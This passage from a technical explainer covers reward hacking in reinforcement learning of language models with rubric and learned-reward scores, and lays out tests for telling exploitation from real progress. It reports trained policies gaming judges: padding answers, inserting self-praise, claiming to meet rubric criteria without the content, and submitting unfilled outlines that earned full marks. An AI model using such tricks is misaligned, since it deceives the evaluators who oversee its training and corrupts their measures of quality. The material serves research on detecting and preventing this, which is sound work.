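| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A judge that misapplies the rubric can't be the main reason for this reversal, because the panel itself preferred the trained policy when it used the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew to nearly three times their original length. In the burn example, a policy could add five doubtful home remedies other than butter without losing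 points.

However, the instructions for the judges without a rubric favored short, accurate answers. These judges had to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Their scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of false claims, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The trained policy may therefore be about as accurate per claim as before. A patient would still read more false claims, but whether the answers are worse overall depends on how much completeness is worth.

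The conflict was smaller with HealthBench's rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. The rubric favored the trained policy while the rubric-free judges favored the untrained one on 33% of the prompts where both methods gave a clear verdict, compared with 70% for the original rubrics. This fits the explanation, but the two sets of rubrics also differ in other ways. Retraining the policy after changing only the weights would be a better test.

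A stronger training judge reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one.

### Can a fixed bias make the curves diverge?

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) again used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward, with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the reference judge. When Qwen3-8B trained on medical prompts, the reference score on HealthBench's hardest questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

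A fixed bias toward a particular style in either judge can create this divergence, although Yang and colleagues argue that no fixed bias can. Their argument does hold for a constant offset, as in Wahi's example. In the invented cases below, the share of answers containing long bulleted lists rises from 10% to 90% during training.

| Bias | True quality | Training judge | Reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
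| Training judge adds 0.3 to answers with lists | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Reference judge subtracts 0.3 from answers with lists | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.33 |

The policy changes how often it uses lists, while both judges' scoring rules stay fixed. If the training judge scores lists too high, the policy is exploiting that error. If the reference judge scores them too low, the answers are improving even though the reference score falls. Diverging curves show that the judges disagree more than before, but not which judge is wrong.

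Yang and colleagues acknowledge that divergence alone can't rule out the possibility that the reference judge's errors change with the policy, so they also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which is much stronger evidence of exploitation than the curves. In science, every late answer also hit the length limit, so missing endings may account for part of the fall.

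### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30–50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one criterion from raising the reward every time.

Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion worth 4 and the other because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation is 2 points for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for the answer that relies on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

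Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average late-training reference score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it.

Most of these results come from single runs. In the one repeated setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, two runs with the same dropout rate scored 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout scored 23.2%. This variation is a reason for caution, though the gain in science is large enough to be more convincing than the others.

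Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes randomly dropping criteria less effective. If three criteria reward the same thing, dropping each with a 50% chance removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher, but the 2.8 comes from comparing it with the worse of the two repeated runs.

### Adding a known bias

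Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training setup in which the bias is known exactly:

training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The average difference between the two scores is therefore half the share of answers with the feature.

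They trained Qwen3-4B on health questions and on instruction-following tasks, each time with a bonus for one of four features: certain words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. In six of the eight combinations, the training score kept climbing while the ordinary judge's score leveled off or fell. In the other two, the model didn't learn to exploit the bonus, possibly because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

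The divergence began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. Features that were initially as common in good answers as in bad ones tended to spread early, because training on quality did not suppress them. Self-praise, which was initially more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to spread on both tasks. This pattern is based on only six cases.

The harm also showed up outside the training scores. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and the one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. But scores from another language-model judge might not reveal the problem. After training on instruction-following tasks, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on a benchmark of precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general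 requests, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

### Answers that claim to be correct

A policy can also learn self-praise when nobody has added a bonus for it to the reward. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a policy for reinforcement learning on rubric scores. In one, the policy learned to imitate complete answers from a stronger "teacher" model that could see the rubric. In the other, the policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. Qwen3-32B then judged both policies' answers during reinforcement learning.

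After 600 training steps on science questions, a phrase search found claims of correctness or compliance in 75.2% of answers from the policy that had imitated complete answers, and in 1.7% of answers from the other policy. For a prompt requesting a derivation in statistical physics, the first policy's answer included claims that it was factual, clearly labeled and at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria. It received full marks without giving the derivation. The other policy's answer included formulas and scored 0.648.

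The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion. The first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. Most of the first policy's drop came from the judge's new verdicts, and a separate check of the quotations removed only another 0.02. So the judge could recognize most of the missing content once it had to quote evidence. But the regrading covered only answers with the flagged phrases, so it would have missed answers that fooled the judge in another way.

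In 41.2% of the first policy's groups, all eight answers had originally received full marks, so there were no differences in rubric score to learn from.

The habit probably came from the teacher, which was instructed to maximize its rubric score. But changing the instructions to ask simply for a complete answer led the policy to exploit the rubric in a different way, by writing outlines with unfilled lines such as "Provide a quantitative example". One outline about computer storage earned 30 points out of 30. Regrading lowered that policy's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

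A different judge may not be enough to catch this. In its main comparison, *OPD Before RL* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with similar warnings about unsupported claims. The 7-billion-parameter policy trained to imitate complete answers scored 0.815 in science, close to the other policy's 0.829. If that score comes from the same stage of training as the 0.404, the two judges gave the same policy very different scores, and GPT-4o-mini is the one that gave too much credit in both earlier experiments.

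## How to tell the explanations apart

A second judge can make the same mistakes as the first, so using it to rescore a policy's answers may not show why the policy's score rose. A developer needs several tests with different weaknesses.

Suppose a developer trains a policy on a learned score alone. Before training and again after 1,000 steps, the policy writes one answer to each of 500 held-out mathematics problems. The average learned score rises from 0.30 to 0.70, but the exact-match check marks none of the answers correct either time. Partial progress, exploitation, a faulty check, or a mixture of these could produce these results.

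### Reading and regrading the answers

The developer starts by comparing 30 randomly chosen answers from late in training with the reference answers. A fault that affects 10% of answers has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in the sample. If the verifier is faulty, some answers will contain the right result in a form it rejects. If the policy has made partial progress, the answers will be real attempts with identifiable mistakes. If it has exploited the reward model, they may be stock phrases, padding or claims of correctness without supporting work.

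The developer then regrades all 500 answers using a second extractor with different rules. If it accepts 150, the developer reads some of those too, in case the second extractor is too lenient. The developer can also write the 500 reference answers in the policy's usual format and run them through the verifier. All of them should pass. If none do, the verifier is broken, regardless of the policy's ability.

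The reference answers may also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and judged 16 of the reference answers incorrect or unphysical. Errors at that rate can't explain a correctness score of zero, because a policy that solved half the problems would still match the reference answers on about 42% of them.

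Reading the responses is a good way to find a broken correctness check. It works less well for separating the other two explanations, because a fluent false derivation looks like an honest attempt unless the reader works through it.

### Easier problems and more samples

Next, the developer writes easier versions of the problems that need the same method but fewer steps. If step reliability rose from 0.5 to 0.7, as in the earlier example of partial progress, the policy should go from solving about 6 of 200 five-step problems to about 34. If the policy has exploited the reward model, it should solve no more than before, and it may solve fewer if it has stopped attempting problems. If the check is faulty, the correctness score may be zero even on sums that the starting policy can clearly do.

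The easier versions can mislead if they allow a shortcut, as some of the small star-graph puzzles did. Drawing more samples on the original problems avoids that risk but can miss real progress. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with a correctness reward, then drew 64 answers to each test problem at several temperatures (which control how random the sampling is). The 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by up to about 35 percentage points on problems it could already solve some of the time, but it solved no new test problems. A developer who looked only at problems the model had never solved would have seen no improvement.

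The developer should also compare checkpoints at more than one temperature. Before training, a higher temperature hurt that model on easy problems and slightly helped on hard ones, but after training it made little difference.

Qin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini grade each solution in two parts. It first checked whether the solution contained every essential step in a summary of the reference solution, then whether the model had carried out those steps correctly. Training mostly improved how correctly the model carried out the steps. Grading the 500 failures the same way could show that the policy had learned the right methods but still made mistakes in using them. But a judge may credit a step that an answer only mentions, so the developer should check some of the grades by hand.

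### Plotting the reward components

If the learned score combines several criteria, the developer plots each one separately. Suppose the score is the average of four: clear presentation, a stated final answer, a suitable method and valid reasoning. If the first two rise from 0.2 to 1.0 and the other two stay at 0.4, the average goes from 0.30 to 0.70 without any improvement in the mathematics. The scores for method and reasoning should rise if the policy is making partial progress, or if it has learned to solve the problems but a faulty check marks its correct answers wrong.

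This test is easy to run but depends on the judge. A single judge call often produces all the scores, so good presentation can raise the reasoning score too. A component can also really improve without helping the answer, as the scores for units and physical principles did in the physics study.

If the reward model outputs a single number, the developer can plot the score against answer length and the number of steps. If the average score has risen but answers of similar length score the same as before, the average rose because the answers got longer.

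In Verma's table for interpreting training curves, a rising reward with falling held-out accuracy indicates reward hacking. The table has no row for this run, whose accuracy started at zero and so couldn't fall.

### Scoring solutions of known quality

The same reward model then scores three other sets of answers to the 500 problems: reference solutions, copies of those solutions with one planted error, and solutions to unrelated problems. Suppose these sets average 0.80, 0.50 and 0.10. The late answers' score of 0.70 is then between the scores for flawed and correct solutions, which fits partial progress. If the averages are instead 0.60, 0.58 and 0.40, the planted errors barely lower the score and the policy's wrong answers score higher than correct solutions, which suggests exploitation. If the check is faulty, the late answers should score about as high as the reference solutions.

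Zheng distinguishes deleting a necessary step, which leaves a gap in the argument, from deleting a restatement, which does no harm. This distinction can make the test more precise. Neither deletion changes the final answer, but if a reward model's score depends on the reasoning, it should fall more when a necessary step is deleted. If the score depends on length, it may change by a similar amount in both cases.

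Reward models vary a good deal on such tests. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports how often a wrong solution outscored the reference solution. The original version of one 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had an error rate above 12% on grade-school problems, while a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had an error rate of 2.76% on a harder set (136 of 4,919 problems).

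The lower rate doesn't rule out exploitation, because training can make a rare type of overrated answer common. Reference solutions can also score low because they are terse, and rewriting them in the policy's style before scoring removes most of that difference. The perturbation tests used on process reward models also help if the developer runs them on answers from late in training.

### Rescoring with an independent reward model

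A reward model not used in training can compare the late answer to each problem with the early one. A 50% win rate for the late answers means no change, and with 500 problems the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If the policy has improved, the late answers should win clearly, whether or not the check is faulty. If the policy has exploited errors specific to the training reward, the late answers should win about half the time or less.

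The test fails if both reward models make the same mistakes, because they can then agree and both be wrong. If the people who labeled the preference data favored long answers, two reward models trained on those labels can both learn to reward length. Both scores will then rise as the policy pads its answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about groups of scorers, noting that averaging reduces errors that differ between members but does not remove the effect of a false cue that they all respond to.

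*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this dependence for ten language-model judges. On a preference benchmark, the average correlation between their errors was 0.206. When one judge was wrong, another was wrong 50% of the time, compared with about 37% overall. By the formula used earlier for correlated verifier errors, ten such judges carry as much information as

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones

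Adding judges can't raise the effective number much further, because it approaches 1 ÷ 0.206, or about 4.9, as the panel grows. Adjusting for question difficulty lowered the correlation from 0.206 to 0.111, so nearly half of it came from some questions being hard for every judge.

Choosing a scorer from another developer may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models' answers to the same questions and found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so two strong scorers may be less independent than they seem. But the ten-judge study found no consistent effect of model family, with a slightly negative effect on one dataset and a positive one on another.

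Neither result isolates the effect of shared training data, which is the main concern with reward models. Both results also come from ordinary answers, while a trained policy writes answers that one scorer is especially likely to overrate. The safest choice is a scorer with a different base model and a different source of labels, such as step-by-step correctness instead of preferences. If it scores the early answers higher, that is strong evidence against progress, once the developer has ruled out a bias against the new style. Higher scores for the late answers are weaker evidence for progress, because the two scorers may share a bias.

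### Tracking the probability of the reference answer

As with the CER score described earlier, the policy's own token probabilities can reveal progress too small to produce a correct answer in 500 attempts.

*GeneralThinker* (2026) gives a simple way to compute them. The developer keeps the reasoning z that the policy wrote for problem x, replaces its final answer with the reference answer a*, and adds up the log-probabilities of the reference answer's tokens:

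log P(a* | x, z) = Σ log P(token t of a* | x, z, earlier tokens of a*)

The probability P(a* | x, z), averaged over many samples of reasoning, is the policy's exact-match rate on that problem. If a correct answer can take several forms, *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the most probable of the approved forms. It also warns against scoring the policy's own answer this way, because that measures only whether the policy is consistent with itself.

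This probability should rise if the policy has made partial progress, but there is no reason for it to rise if the policy has exploited the reward model. If the extractor is faulty, the probability may already be high. But if the policy always writes "forty-three" and the reference is "43", the probability will be low even though the policy is right.

The best evidence for this measure comes from comparisons of models in early development. *Signal and Noise* (2025) replaced each benchmark's usual metric with the likelihood of the correct answer. On 90% of benchmarks, this made results from 150-million-parameter models better at predicting which option would win at 1 billion parameters. The gains were largest on tasks that the small models couldn't do at all, which resembles the invented run. But reinforcement learning changes a policy's probabilities differently, so the result may not carry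 over.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues measured accuracy and likelihood before and after training. The table gives accuracy when the model always picks its most probable token, and the reference answer's average log-probability per token. MATH and DeepScaleR are sets of mathematics problems.

| Model and problems | Training | Accuracy | Log-probability |
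|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | Correctness reward | 17.1% → 42.7% | −4.21 → −2.63 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | Correctness reward | 21.2% → 55.9% | −2.19 → −2.11 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | Correctness reward | 14.0% → 38.3% | −2.57 → −3.55 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | Imitating reference answers, without reasoning | 17.1% → 14.4% | −4.21 → −0.97 |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | Log-probability as the reward | 14.0% → 37.9% | −2.57 → −0.59 |

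In the third row, accuracy more than doubled while the log-probability fell. For example, a policy might give the reference answer a probability of 0.1 on each of ten problems before training, then 0.9 on four and 0.0001 on six afterward. Its expected accuracy would rise from 10% to 36%, but its average log-probability would fall from −2.3 to −5.6, because the logarithm heavily penalizes near-zero probabilities.

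Part of the fall in the third row may come from how the figures were estimated. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used one sample of reasoning per problem for these figures. With 32 samples, the trained model's figure was −2.38, but they give no 32-sample figure for the starting model.

The fourth row is the more serious warning for the invented run, because the log-probability rose sharply while accuracy fell. A model can learn what answers usually look like without getting better at finding the right one. A higher likelihood need not mean better reasoning on proof problems either. Training on log-probability raised the Llama model's log-probability from −1.29 to −1.11 while its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9.

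To catch some of these cases, the developer can also compute, as a control, the probability of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as the reference answer to a different problem. If the probabilities of the right and wrong answers both rise tenfold, the policy has probably only learned to put a number in the box. The developer should report both the average probability, which is the success rate, and the average log-probability, which can reveal changes on problems where success is still extremely rare. For long reference answers, only the log-probability is practical, because fifty tokens at a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 0.00001. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also notes this difficulty.

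Signs of the right answer inside a model are harder still to interpret. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) used a simple classifier to pick the right answer out of 40 possibilities from a model's internal state, on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. The classifier was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance, but a baseline that used only how common each answer was reached 4.8%. Even if the internal state does contain information about the right answer, the model may not be using it.

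### Finding the first error

The most direct test of partial progress is to have experts mark the first false step in each solution, using a mixed sample from early and late checkpoints. If each step is correct independently with probability q, a solution has on average q ÷ (1 − q) correct steps before its first error. If q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that average rises from 1 to 2.3. With 50 solutions from each checkpoint, this increase is about three times its standard error, before allowing for mistakes by the experts.

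If the policy has exploited the reward model, the first error should come no later, or the experts may find few claims they can check. If the correctness check is faulty, the experts should find no errors in many of the late solutions. Padding can look like progress because it adds harmless steps before the first mistake, so experts should count only steps that make a checkable claim.

Experts often disagree about where the first error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators examined 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact first wrong step and 64% to within one step. On logic puzzles, the three annotators in *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) agreed about 91% of the time when labeling errors in steps, so agreement depends on the task and on what the annotators have to decide. Disagreement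 adds noise to the results for both checkpoints. An average over many solutions can still show a shift, but a verdict on any single solution is much less reliable.

*LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, used three annotators per solution and kept only labels that at least two agreed on. This rule suits a benchmark, but in a comparison of two checkpoints it could discard more solutions from one than the other, so the developer should report how many it removes from each. *MathDebugger* (2025), a large audit, took 30 annotators, 10 reviewers, two months and about $50,000, but comparing 100 solutions would cost far less.

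The experts should not know which checkpoint wrote a solution or that all 500 answers failed exact match. Someone who believes an answer is wrong will look for a mistake until they find one, which could hide cases where exact match rejected a correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues found this effect in language models when they gave seven of them correct solutions along with a wrong answer described as "known correct". The share of solutions the models marked as flawed rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they located the error in a step in the middle of the reasoning. When a solution was wrong and the supplied answer matched its conclusion, the models flagged far fewer errors than when they were given no answer.

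Language models are not yet a good substitute for the experts. Without the reference answer, the eight models in the main experiment found the exact first error in an average of 26% of flawed solutions. With the answer, they found it in 38%, but they also placed it too late more often. If the developer gave them the answer only for the late checkpoint, these later placements could look like progress.

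### Putting the results together

| Test | Partial progress | Exploitation | Faulty check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and regrade | Real attempts with mistakes | Padding, stock text or empty claims | Correct answers that the verifier rejected | Fluent errors look like honest attempts; lenient extractors accept wrong answers |
| Easier problems, more samples | More easy problems solved, perhaps a few originals | No gain, or a loss | Zero even on trivial problems | Easy versions may allow shortcuts; hard problems may stay unsolved despite progress |
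| Reward components | Method and reasoning rise | Presentation, format or length rises | Method and reasoning rise | One judge's impression can affect every component |
| Solutions of known quality | Late answers score between flawed and correct ones | Wrong answers score as high as correct ones | Late answers score like correct ones | Reference solutions may differ in style |
| Independent reward model | Late answers win | Late answers win half the time or less | Late answers win | The scorers may share a bias |
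| Probability of the reference answer | Rises more than for a wrong answer | No relative rise | High, if the policy uses the reference's form | Likelihood and accuracy can move in opposite directions |
| First error | Comes later | Comes no later, or little to check | Often absent | Experts disagree; padding delays the error |

The developer should first make sure the verifier works, because results on easier problems mean little if it rejects every correct answer. Even then, the results will often be mixed. Suppose the repaired verifier still finds no correct answers, the policy solves 10 of 200 easier problems instead of 6, and the independent scorer rates the late answers higher 56% of the time. Suppose also that the reward model gives solutions with planted errors the same score as correct ones. The change from 6 to 10 is within chance, and the scorer and the reward model could both be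 favoring longer answers. Most of the rise in reward-model score is probably exploitation, though the policy may have improved a little.

### What to report

A report on this run should give both measures, with enough detail to interpret them. For example, it could say, "On 500 fixed problems, with one sample each, the learned score rose by 0.40 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.43). Exact match was 0 of 500 at both checkpoints, for an upper bound of 0.6%. A second extractor also found no correct answers. The learned score was the training reward." The 95% interval assumes that the change per problem has a standard deviation of 0.3. It shows how precisely the developer measured the average score, but not whether the score reflects correctness.

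The report should also name the extractor and give the length limit and sampling settings. Verma found that one trained model beat its starting version by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable token, but lost by 23.6 points when both used their longer reasoning mode. If each problem has several samples, the interval should come from resampling whole problems, since answers to the same problem are not independent.

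An exact test is needed when only a few problems change between correct and incorrect. In one comparison by Zheng, five problems changed in one direction and none in the other. A resampling interval excluded zero, but an exact paired test gave a p-value of 0.0625. If a later checkpoint still solved every problem the earlier one did, it would have to solve at least six more for the same test to give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

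These intervals describe one training run, and a second run with a different random seed may give a different result. Verma estimates that if accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two methods takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 100. Few developers can afford that many runs, but they can at least report how many they did.

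### Choosing a checkpoint when the measures disagree

If the goal is correct answers and accuracy differs clearly between checkpoints, the developer should choose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out problems, even if another has a higher learned score. The developer should choose the measure before seeing the results. In Verma's comparison of training methods, one method led on held-out accuracy at step 40 and another had the highest training reward over 100 steps, so a developer who chose the measure afterward could have picked either method as the better one.

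The evaluation also has to be large enough. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. Picking the best of many checkpoints makes such overestimates more likely, so the developer should test the chosen one again on problems that weren't used to choose it.

When every checkpoint has zero accuracy, a developer can't use accuracy to choose among them. The next best measure is accuracy on easier problems that need the same method, followed by the probability of the reference answer relative to a wrong one. An independent scorer can break a tie. For rubric rewards, the exploitation rate and the self-internalization gap can help the developer decide when to stop training. If a later checkpoint is better only on the training score, the developer has no good reason to prefer it, and the earlier one has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model.

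A run can continue even after an earlier checkpoint is chosen. Verma reports that measured accuracy trailed signs of learning by roughly 50 to 100 steps in his experiments, and that one model's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps. If the other tests show progress, it makes sense to continue for a number of steps fixed in advance and then repeat the tests. Without that limit, the possibility of a late breakthrough could justify continuing any run.

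### When a reward score counts as evidence

A higher reward score is good evidence of improvement if it meets three conditions. First, nobody has optimized against the scorer. This rules out the training reward and any scorer the developer used to select the answers or the checkpoint. Even an independent scorer gradually becomes less independent if the developer keeps adjusting the training recipe to raise its score.

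Second, the developer has validated the scorer on the current policy's answers. The scorer's accuracy on an old benchmark may no longer apply, because training moves the policy away from the text the reward model learned from, as Pan and colleagues also point out. In the invented run, the developer cannot validate the scorer against exact match, because every answer has the same grade, but can use the experts' first-error labels or easier problems that the policy sometimes solves.

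Third, both checkpoints are scored on the same prompts, so the constants that differ between prompts cancel. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relationship between a response's score and its rank also varied by prompt.

These conditions may be hard to meet for developers who have no answer key and can't afford experts. Training on a learned reward can work, but a rising score alone can't show that it has, because exploiting the reward model would also raise the score. The rise from 0.30 to 0.70 meets only the third condition, since it shows that the training algorithm succeeded in raising the score.

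A training score is more informative when it doesn't rise. If it had stayed at 0.30 for 1,000 steps, the developer would have known that the policy wasn't learning to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and could have looked for a fault in the training setup before running any of these tests.
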